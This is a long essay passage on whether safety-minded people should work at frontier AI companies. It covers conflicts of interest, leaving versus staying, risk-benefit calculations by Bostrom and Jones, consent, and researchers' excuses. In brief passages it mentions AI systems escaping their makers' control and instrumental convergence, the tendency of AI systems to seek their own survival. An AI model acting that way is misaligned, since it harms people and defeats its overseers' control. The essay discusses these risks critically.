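In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader named Adam asked why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe would accept shares that could lose value if he said so. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He said he might donate some of it, but he also cared about his own security and perhaps having children. He would take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. Another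 Anthropic employee with shares said that friends, status and a secure job were sources of bias, but thought that the shares added very little, and acknowledged that this might not be true of others. Anthropic has since gone public, which made many of its staff millionaires and some of them billionaires, according to *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (CBS News, 2026).

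### Safety research and capability research

The argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), the career advice organization 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, designing safety policies and protecting models from theft. It says the great majority of other jobs, from training larger models to sales and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI. It advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them.

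The overall verdict of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is "it's complicated". In its forum announcement of the revised article, 80,000 Hours said that events since 2023 had made it more worried about these jobs. It also discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Safety research can itself speed up AI. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people preferred when comparing its outputs. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, and it also made models much more useful to customers. 80,000 Hours says the method arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still lowers risk on balance.

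Whether a technique is worth having if it also brings superintelligence closer depends, as with joining a race, on how much risk each lost month adds. If each month adds one percentage point, a technique that lowers the risk of catastrophe by two points is worth having only if it brings superintelligence closer by less than two months. If each month adds a quarter of a point, the limit is eight months.

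Critics think safety-minded people have already failed this test. Dario Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI and also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. The critics say he and his colleagues showed everyone else that making such models bigger would make them more capable, and then founded Anthropic, which gave OpenAI another rival. The usual defence is that another company would soon have found the same thing, but Google had invented the underlying design and was slower to build on it, so the discovery might have come years later without them. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers helped speed up the field, citing Amodei's early GPT work, though he also thinks parts of the safety community have been too fastidious about such effects.

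A person can also add to the danger by lending the company her reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, objects to safety organizations sending talented idealists to the leading AI companies. It argues that it would be better for less talented, "sketchy-looking" people to take the jobs, because the public would then be less inclined to trust the companies. This reverses the usual worry that a worse person would fill the position. The argument is plausible for someone whose main contribution is her good name, but it is a poor reason to put an incompetent person in charge of a model's security.

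Carlsmith published his doubts partly to limit this effect, so that readers could see how much endorsement his move implied. That works for people who read the post, but it is very long, and most people will learn only that a well-known critic of AI development has joined Anthropic.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Bengio asked employees of frontier AI companies who put safety first to leave. He addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and said he wasn't judging people who stayed. He wrote that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change.

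Bengio thinks the safety work is failing to slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubts that governments will regulate AI in time. He offers researchers an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he said it lacked time and people. His view calls for some caution because he was recruiting for his own organization, but funded jobs there weaken the claim that safety researchers have nowhere better to work.

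Bengio's complaint about speed doesn't settle the matter, because a safety team can fail to slow a company down and still make its system less likely to kill people. Someone who expects the race to continue whatever she does will care mostly about making the system safer. To persuade her to leave, Bengio has to show that leaving would slow the race, or that LawZero's work would make the leading companies' systems safer than her own work does.

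His call also has the drawback that Hirschman expected of exit, since the employees who remain will be less inclined to object. Employees who leave together might attract enough attention to make up for this, but if they leave one at a time, the company could face less opposition than before. An employee deciding alone usually doesn't know whether others will leave too.

### How the threat of leaving gives influence

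Hirschman thought that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave. She doesn't have to threaten to quit if her managers know that she has somewhere to go and that they would miss her. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that AI companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", because the companies would then struggle to keep and hire talented people. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit.

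The most powerful use of this threat so far was to get Sam Altman reinstated at OpenAI, not to slow AI development. The board dismissed him in autumn 2023, alleging that he had been dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and then replaced the board. The threat worked because so many employees joined it and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

A safety researcher who threatens to quit usually has less leverage than an engineer who runs the training. If she leaves, the next model may still arrive on time, whereas losing the engineer could delay it by months. So the people with the most leverage are often those whose daily work adds most to the danger, and 80,000 Hours would mostly advise people not to take those jobs. A safety researcher's departure can still embarrass the company, but only if she says why she left.

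Publicly explaining a resignation can damage a career. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, compared American and British officials. It found that few senior Americans who resigned over a disagreement said so publicly, and that those who did seldom held high office again. British ministers who resigned kept their seats in Parliament, where they could explain themselves, and often returned to government later. A British minister's threat to resign was easier to believe because carrying it out did less harm to the minister's career. AI researchers who object have one advantage over the American officials, which is that a growing number of organizations want to hire them. Joe Benton, for instance, said in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was going to METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems. But researchers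 with large holdings of unvested shares have a financial reason to stay.

An organization can also tolerate a critic and ignore her. Hirschman took his example from James Thomson, a former official who described how Lyndon Johnson's government handled doubts about the Vietnam War. George Ball, a senior diplomat, became the official devil's advocate, and his colleagues invited him to make his case from time to time. Ball then felt he had done his duty and his colleagues felt they had heard both sides, but the war continued. Thomson wrote that Johnson would greet another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman explained that once everybody knows what a critic will say, they can discount it in advance, and they also stop expecting him to resign.

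The same thing could easily happen to a safety researcher. Her managers know she will ask for a delay, so they let her ask, thank her, and release the model on the planned date. 80,000 Hours warns that the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a main reason to join. It advises employees to choose which disagreements to press and to do their ordinary work very well, since criticism counts for more when it comes from a high performer. This is sensible, but someone who keeps saving her influence for a more important disagreement may never use it. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells frontier company staff that their influence may disappear soon. That would happen if AI systems took over more of the research, because a company would then lose less when a researcher quit.

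The record of influence from inside is mixed. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got clarifications and commitments from it. It also thinks that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024 after their team reportedly did not receive computing power that the company had publicly promised. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, describes spending months looking for someone powerful there who would say no. Turner says the company let a proposal sit until Google had signed the deal that Turner was trying to influence.

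Insiders don't always have better information than outsiders. Wiblin criticizes Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal law that would have made it very hard for the US government to halt a dangerous training run. He says the secrecy made it difficult for employees as well as outsiders to object. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, so people outside the company got some of what they wanted.

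### Conditions for leaving, written in advance

Hirschman noticed that people can come to believe that the worse their organization behaves, the more important it is for them to stay. A safety researcher might think that a reckless company needs her even more than a careful one. She could be right, but if she always reasons this way, nothing the company does will make her leave. One remedy is to decide beforehand what conduct would make her resign.

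Suppose that Ruth is about to join a frontier company as a safety researcher. A week before she starts, she writes down five things that would make her leave:

1. The company releases a model without running the safety tests that its policy requires.
2. I spend less than half my time on safety research for six months.
3. The company stops me from criticizing it in public.
4. I lose trust in the honesty of its leaders.
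5. I come to think that the company does more harm than good.

The first condition depends on a policy that the company can change. A year later the company follows the correct procedure to make one of the tests optional, then releases a model without running it. Ruth's condition has not been met, because the policy no longer requires the test. She could have avoided this problem by copying the list of tests into her note. Critics have accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy. Carlsmith thinks the changes may have been reasonable, but he says the possibility of such revisions shows the limits of voluntary policies.

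Her second condition depends on what counts as safety research. She has spent the spring speeding up training software that the whole company uses. Safety takes up 70% of her time if that work counts and 40% if it doesn't. She could have written the condition to exclude work that the teams building more capable models also rely on.

The third condition is easy to judge if a manager refuses permission in writing, but harder if Ruth has stopped writing because she is busy and doesn't want to upset the people she has lunch with. Carlsmith anticipated this problem. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he said that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Ruth could make the condition stricter by setting a minimum, such as two critical essays a year.

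Ruth can always reinterpret the last two. If the leaders go back on something they said, she can decide that circumstances changed. Carlsmith discusses evidence that some early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI, though Anthropic now pushes it. He says that breaking a promise would be bad, but that it is different from sincerely intending to hold back and later changing one's mind. The distinction is reasonable, and Ruth could draw it every time the leaders change course. She can also raise her estimate of the good she is doing whenever her estimate of the harm goes up.

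Those are the conditions that matter most. The checkable ones can also be misleading, for example if somebody forgets to run a test on a small, harmless model. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a similar reason for not naming a level of AI capability at which he would stop development if he ran such a company. In an interview quoted under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said that he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, he would ask what a pause would achieve, particularly whether other companies and governments would respond or just laugh. That is a sensible question, but it means that nobody can tell in advance when he would stop.

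Ruth could instead treat the first three conditions as triggers for a review. If one is met, she has to reconsider the last two with a friend whose income doesn't depend on the company, and compare her current view with the estimates she wrote down before she joined. *When would you leave Anthropic?* describes how lovkush suggested something like this to an Anthropic capabilities researcher at a party. The researcher thought that people would write their public lists of red lines by copying a standard statement that committed them to nothing. lovkush proposed that employees should say every six months that they had reflected on the risks and decided to stay or leave, since fewer people would lie about having reflected than would write a vague promise and later change their minds.

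The friend can check some of Ruth's conditions better than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published its test results, but only Ruth knows how she spends her time, and confidentiality may prevent her from describing the incident that destroyed her trust. She also has to decide whether to show the list to her managers. If she keeps it private, it may help her leave at the right time, but it can't influence the company.

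## The argument that the benefits are worth the risk

Some people argue that the benefits of AI justify accepting some chance of catastrophe. They expect it to cure diseases and end poverty, and they point out that people die while it is delayed. They therefore want AI built, whereas someone who builds it only because a rival otherwise would can still wish that nobody did.

Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. He says that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he opposes a complete ban partly because the idea of never getting the cures "doesn't sit right with me", and partly because other countries would build the technology anyway.

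Sam Altman has also expressed both enthusiasm and alarm. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that in 2023 interviews Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Statements like these leave open how large a risk the benefits would justify, but two academics have tried to work it out.

### A calculation in years of life

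The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the dangers of superintelligence widely known. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he now compares building it to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal heart condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the average remaining lifespan would rise to about 1,400 years. If the chance that launching it kills everybody at once is *x*, launching gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

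The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be one in three. The calculation also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, although, as Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he gives each extra year less value than the one before, the best delays are somewhat longer.

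### When waiting lowers the risk

Many worried people would prefer to build superintelligence later, an option left out of a choice between building it now and never building it. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei says that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

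If the risk today is 20%, launching now gives each person an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. In Bostrom's model each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18%. If the year halves the risk to 10%, each person gains about 110 years on average.

Bostrom also derives the best time to wait, *t*, in years:

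*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the formula gives a wait of about two and a half years, by which time the risk is 3.4%. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

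But Bostrom overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. He gets 2.5% a year by assuming a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average. Real death rates rise with age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point, and the best wait in the halving example is more than four years.

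The same figure gives a rough test for anyone whose work speeds up AI. Bringing superintelligence forward by a month could save at most about five million lives, or 0.065% of humanity. If losing a month of safety work raises the chance of extinction by more than 0.065 percentage points, the expected deaths outnumber the lives saved. A researcher who thinks each lost month adds even a quarter of a percentage point therefore can't justify hurrying on the grounds that it would save sick people.

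Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they have a finished system, then pause briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study that system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Countries might cheat in secret, a temporary ban might become permanent, or chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Those are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that the best available pause would be worse than none.

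### Wealth and future generations

The Stanford economist Charles Jones was struck that developers and investors such as Altman both praised and feared AI, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, published by his institute, SIEPR. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. In his model, society should keep using the AI until that multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

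How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 1%. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and taking a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard assumption that makes each doubling worth less than the last, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

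Longer lives justify far more risk than money does. In a second model with the more cautious assumption about money, Jones finds that society should accept a single risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% annual growth, and only up to 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. These figures are based on average American consumption. Poorer people would have reason to accept more risk because extra money matters more to them.

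Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who don't exist yet. His earlier work often emphasized them, and Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If later generations could build superintelligence safely, launching now would not benefit them, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Counting only 70 years of life for each of them would then lower the break-even risk from 97% to about one in 64,000.

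But if the choice is to launch now or never, launching would give those future people 1,400 years each instead of 70, and the break-even risk rises back to about 95%. Jones similarly finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. Concern for future generations therefore supports caution mainly when people can still build the technology later.

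In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would use the surgery metaphor to promote acceleration, then defend only the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete ethical view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one.

### Consent

A surgeon asks for the patient's consent before operating, but Häggström observes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. He contrasts Altman with an imagined taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car.

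Häggström wants democratic consent, and in *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom and Amodei, he asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, because giving each person a veto would stop almost every large project. He doubts that a majority would consent, because he thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

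Defenders of the argument can answer that dying patients haven't consented to a delay either. If a healthy majority votes to wait, some of the sick will die because of it. If the risk is 20% now, someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would do better to wait a year only if the risk fell below about 11% in that time. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting. This is a serious reply, but it supports giving the sick a say rather than letting a company decide for them. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and adding up life-years ignores that difference.

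### Who decides, and on what evidence

The people who decide whether to take the risk may gain more than the people they endanger. Some of the deciders own stock, and Bostrom notes that those who take part in a successful launch could get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him.

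Self-interest may not make AI executives careful enough, despite the usual reply that they would die with everybody else. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Bostrom's analysis also suggests that people who are comfortable and healthy should prefer to wait longer than people who are old, sick or poor. Most AI executives are comfortable and not old, so a wish to extend their own lives probably doesn't explain their hurry.

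Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and Amodei no longer likes to give one. Häggström reports that Amodei once put it at 10 to 25%. In Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, Amodei says that a figure such as 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice", but that the danger is very low if the industry makes the right choices and higher if it doesn't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the same objection to asking whether the benefits are worth a fixed risk. He is right that people needn't accept a risk they could remove, but anyone weighing benefits against risks still has to estimate how likely the industry is to make the right choices. As thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job well.

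One response to bad estimates is to require that benefits far exceed harms. William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, and in 2024 he proposed principles for those racing to build AI that can do most things a human can. One forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggested that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but that ten times might be, if the decision-makers were confident their estimates weren't wrong by a factor of ten.

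A critic replied that honest developers held to such a margin would almost never be able to act. Saunders then dropped the tenfold figure and suggested a standard closer to a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-makers' bias.

Even the tenfold margin would do little to restrain someone who accepts Bostrom's simplest calculation, because it lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 77%. The margin matters more if superintelligence would add just 20 years to the average life, because it then lowers the highest acceptable risk from 33% to about 5%. But a tenfold margin can't correct for a mistake about whether future generations count, since that choice can change the highest acceptable risk by a factor of about 60,000.

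### The view that AI successors would be a good outcome

All these calculations treat human extinction as a disaster. Häggström mentions a minority he calls "AI successionists", who would favour AIs replacing humanity. They can argue that artificial minds might live better lives than ours, and in much greater numbers. If so, extinction could be part of a good outcome, and even a 100% chance of it might not be a reason to stop.

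This argument works only if the AIs have experiences and lives worth living, but a system that escaped its makers' control might have neither. Even if it had both, killing eight billion people to make room for it would be monstrous. Someone could consistently welcome a future with many artificial minds and still insist that the humans survive.

### Why the argument rarely says when to stop

In principle, this justification is conditional, because it fails once the risk exceeds the break-even point. But people who use it seldom name that point, and if it is as high as 97%, hardly any evidence of danger could raise the estimated risk enough to reach it. An increase from 5% to 15% would not change whether they should build. There would also always be further benefits to pursue. After a cure for cancer, there would still be heart disease to cure, and a more capable model could bring more cures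 along with more danger.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has, unusually, stated how much risk he would accept. According to Häggström, Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each new model separately, since humanity would probably not survive 35 independent 2% risks of extinction.

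Jones's first model also implies a point at which AI development should stop, because as people get richer, they have more to lose from extinction and less to gain from further growth. This applies to someone who builds AI to end poverty, but much less to someone who builds it to end disease, because her reason to continue stays just as strong as long as people are dying.

Employees who accept the benefits argument are therefore more likely to dispute how fast to build, and with what tests, than whether to build at all. Amodei reasons this way too. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much more significant action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", but he didn't say what evidence would be enough. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, but he replied "It doesn't mean that" when CBS News asked whether Anthropic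 would stop releasing more advanced models.

Dissent can sometimes lead a company to set a limit that its leaders had omitted. According to Saunders, an early draft of OpenAI's safety framework left open whether the company would release a system it had rated a critical risk, and a senior executive asked whether it might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues objected. OpenAI then committed not to release such a system unless it first reduced the risk, which gave employees a specific promise to hold it to.

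## Denials of responsibility and of danger

Most people who justify their work by citing a race, their influence inside a company or the benefits of AI accept that AI is dangerous. Other researchers see no need for such a justification, because they think that the danger is too remote to matter or that dealing with it is somebody else's job. Some say they only do the science, and others say that users or governments decide what happens to it. A few admit that the problem was too interesting to leave, which explains why they did the work without defending it.

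### The danger is remote

Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 69 people in 2018 and 2019 for *Bright and Dark Imagining*. Five were executives, and the other 64 were building AI tools such as a fraud detector for banks and a healthcare robot. One, whom they call Thomas, thought that an apocalyptic future was "really far away". Another, Matthew, didn't feel very guilty about replacing human workers, because AI would displace only a tiny percentage of them each year. He compared this to heating a frog so slowly that it doesn't notice, which is an odd defence because it implies that gradual replacement still harms the workers.

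The remoteness of a danger can be a good reason to carry on if there will be time to deal with it later. But a researcher whose job is to make AI more capable is also trying to bring the danger closer, so the better she does her job, the sooner this reason stops applying.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that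 researchers should be concerned. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI, or thought that researchers other than themselves should be concerned.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

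However, people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. When Field randomly assigned respondents short readings, some of which argued that AI was dangerous, their views hardly changed. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments.

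Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. The answers date from early 2025 at the latest, and opinions about when AGI will arrive go out of date quickly.

### "I only do the science"

Several people who spoke to Hagtvedt and colleagues separated research from its consequences. Bob, who developed medical AI, said that researchers like him "do not care too much" about where their work will lead. Nick, who automated office processes, said of AI ethics, "that's really not my field."

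Researchers who deny responsibility have a decent argument. A computer scientist has no special training in ethics or public policy, and nobody elected her to decide which technologies society should have. If every researcher worked only on what she thought good for the world, a few thousand people with similar backgrounds would make that decision for everyone else.

But technical work often involves moral choices that nobody else is in a position to make. In *Not in my AI* (Nichol, Halley and colleagues, 2022), one developer discussed algorithms that decide whether to pay health insurance claims. Adjusting such an algorithm to refuse fewer valid claims usually means that it pays more invalid ones. The developer said that the people commissioning the work didn't really understand this setting, so the data scientist had to choose it. This developer preferred to see claims paid. A data scientist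 who insisted that she only did the science would still have had to choose a setting that affected who got treatment.

In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue that companies depend on AI developers but push them aside as moral agents. They connect developers' excuses to "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. In their view, developers feel responsible for more than their narrow role but lack a strong professional community to scrutinize their choices.

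Griffin interviewed 40 developers from various industries and countries in 2022. Seventeen thought their occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, and some explained that the field was too new for anyone to have examined the question. Griffin also asked whether they could pause a project to investigate a possible harm. Of the 37 who answered, 17 said yes, 13 said they could only raise it with a manager, and seven said no. So "I only do the science" fairly described the powers of only some of them. Several developers made trade-offs between safety and fairness as part of their ordinary technical work, and only occasionally noticed that these were ethical decisions.

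Telling programmers that bias in AI is somebody else's job may affect how strongly they intend to correct it. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two texts, both of which attributed their message to leading experts. One told programmers to concentrate on technical tasks and leave bias to governments, companies and specialized teams, while the other told them that they shared the responsibility. The programmers then rated their intention to correct bias on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.72 among those told to leave bias to others and 5.36 among those told they shared the responsibility.

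Almost all of this difference came from the half of the sample that was more comfortable with inequality between social groups. That half averaged 3.71 or 5.02, depending on which text they read, while the other half averaged between 5.6 and 5.7 with either text. The dividing line was only 2.5 out of seven, so the more comfortable half probably included many people who mildly opposed inequality.

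The experiment had no control group that read neither text, so it can't show whether one message weakened people's intentions or the other strengthened them. It also measured what programmers said, a few minutes after reading, they would do about bias, which is very different from refusing to train a dangerous model when a manager is waiting for it.

### "Other people decide how to use it"

Nick also told Hagtvedt and colleagues that "bad people can do bad things with everything", and gave the example of someone who uses a 3D printer to make a gun. This can be a good defence for someone who makes 3D printers, depending on how much harm a user can do with the product, how easily the maker could have foreseen that harm, and whether the maker could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

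The structure of the software industry makes this reasoning easy. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often didn't see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as within their power, abilities or responsibility. Widder and Nafus relate this to developers building AI systems by combining ready-made modules that have passed through many hands. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder points out that an engineer may not know how the data she relies on was collected, or how customers will use what she makes.

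*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates the finding that an engineer may then take responsibility only for the component she controls. If everybody does this, nobody takes responsibility for harm that comes from combining the components. Suppose an engineer writes a face-matching module accurate enough to sort holiday photographs, and a police force uses it to pick out suspects. The engineer says she never meant it for that, and the police say they bought a working product. An innocent person may go to jail even if both statements are true.

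Companies can reason this way too. Widder writes that OpenAI denied responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had subcontracted the work. He compares this to Nike's first response to criticism of the sweatshops that made its shoes.

Many experts reject this defence when it comes from the companies that build the most general systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and gave primary responsibility for most of them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study compares this to aviation, where passengers suffer most from a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing one. Because the experts assigned responsibility to types of organization, an employee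 could agree with them about her company and still say that her own part was too small to count.

One of the main dangers that frontier researchers discuss is that an AI system could escape its makers' control and do harm on its own initiative. The defence doesn't apply to this danger, because there would be no bad user to blame.

### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1954 he told a US security hearing that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have had your technical success. In 1949, when the available design was poor, he had opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but a much better design in 1951 helped change his mind. Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase the remark when people asked how he could work on dangerous technology,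 but he had stopped by the time he spoke to The New York Times in 2023.

The remark is about motive, not whether the work was right. It is a weak excuse, because finding work interesting doesn't make someone less responsible for it. But it may be more honest than some other justifications. If a researcher would have done the work anyway out of curiosity, her argument about China or curing cancer isn't why she does it.

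Hagtvedt and colleagues describe how interesting work can distract people from danger. Their interviewees were often surprised by their own creations. Eric wrote a simple chess program and then couldn't understand some of its moves. Barry trained a neural network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target, and found that it had also sorted the drugs into classes, which he called "super cool". Surprises like these led to what Hagtvedt and colleagues call bright imagining, in which people came to see the technology as almost magical, pictured the good it would do, and left policymakers, ethicists or general rules to deal with any harm.

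Surprises outside the technical work tended to have the opposite effect. Josh saw fear in users' eyes while testing a healthcare robot. Ellen had thought human-level AI would be "so cool" until an ethics discussion in a zoology professor's course made her consider what it would mean. Such experiences led to dark imagining, in which people pictured specific harms, felt personally responsible and built limits into their tools. About half of the creators mostly imagined bright futures, and about 30% mostly imagined dark ones.

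All this evidence comes from people recalling their own pasts, so the surprises may not have caused the change. Someone already uneasy about AI is more likely to attend an ethics discussion, and perhaps more likely to notice that a user is frightened. Still, the balance between pleasant and troubling surprises plausibly matters. An engineer may get a pleasant technical surprise every week but will meet a frightened user only if somebody arranges a user test.

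People who engaged in dark imagining seldom gave up the work. Most redesigned their tools, although one, Adam, moved into AI safety research. They had also come to see their systems as machines they could understand and control, which seems to be part of why they felt responsible. Frontier researchers may instead be frightened because nobody fully understands what they are building, and it isn't clear that this fear would lead to the same sense of responsibility.

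Leaving the argument until after the technical success, as Oppenheimer described, is also more dangerous with AI than it was with the bomb. A sufficiently capable AI system might act before people had finished arguing, whereas a finished bomb normally sits in storage until somebody decides to use it.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that most people avoid harming others partly because they would condemn themselves if they did. He described eight ways people switch off this self-condemnation, which let them do harm without much guilt while still believing that harm is wrong.

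Suppose Daniel helped train a language model that criminals are using to trick pensioners out of their savings. He could use any of the eight justifications.

| Mechanism | How it works | What Daniel might say or do |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "The same model helps doctors to diagnose cancer." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a milder name | He calls the thefts "off-policy usage" in his report. |
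| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | "Ordinary telephone fraud costs people far more." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attributes the decision to someone in authority | "The head of product chose the release date." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the blame across a group | "Six hundred people worked on that model." |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Ignores the harm or plays it down | He never opens the fraud reports, and assumes that the banks refund everyone. |
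| Dehumanization | Stops treating the victims as people | He refers to them as 0.02% of sessions. |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims responsible | "Who sends money to a stranger?" |

Bandura's theory is about how these thoughts affect Daniel as well as what he says. To show that he is morally disengaged, one would need evidence that the thoughts prevent guilt he would otherwise feel, and his statements alone don't provide it. Six hundred people may really have worked on the model, in which case he would have every right to say so.

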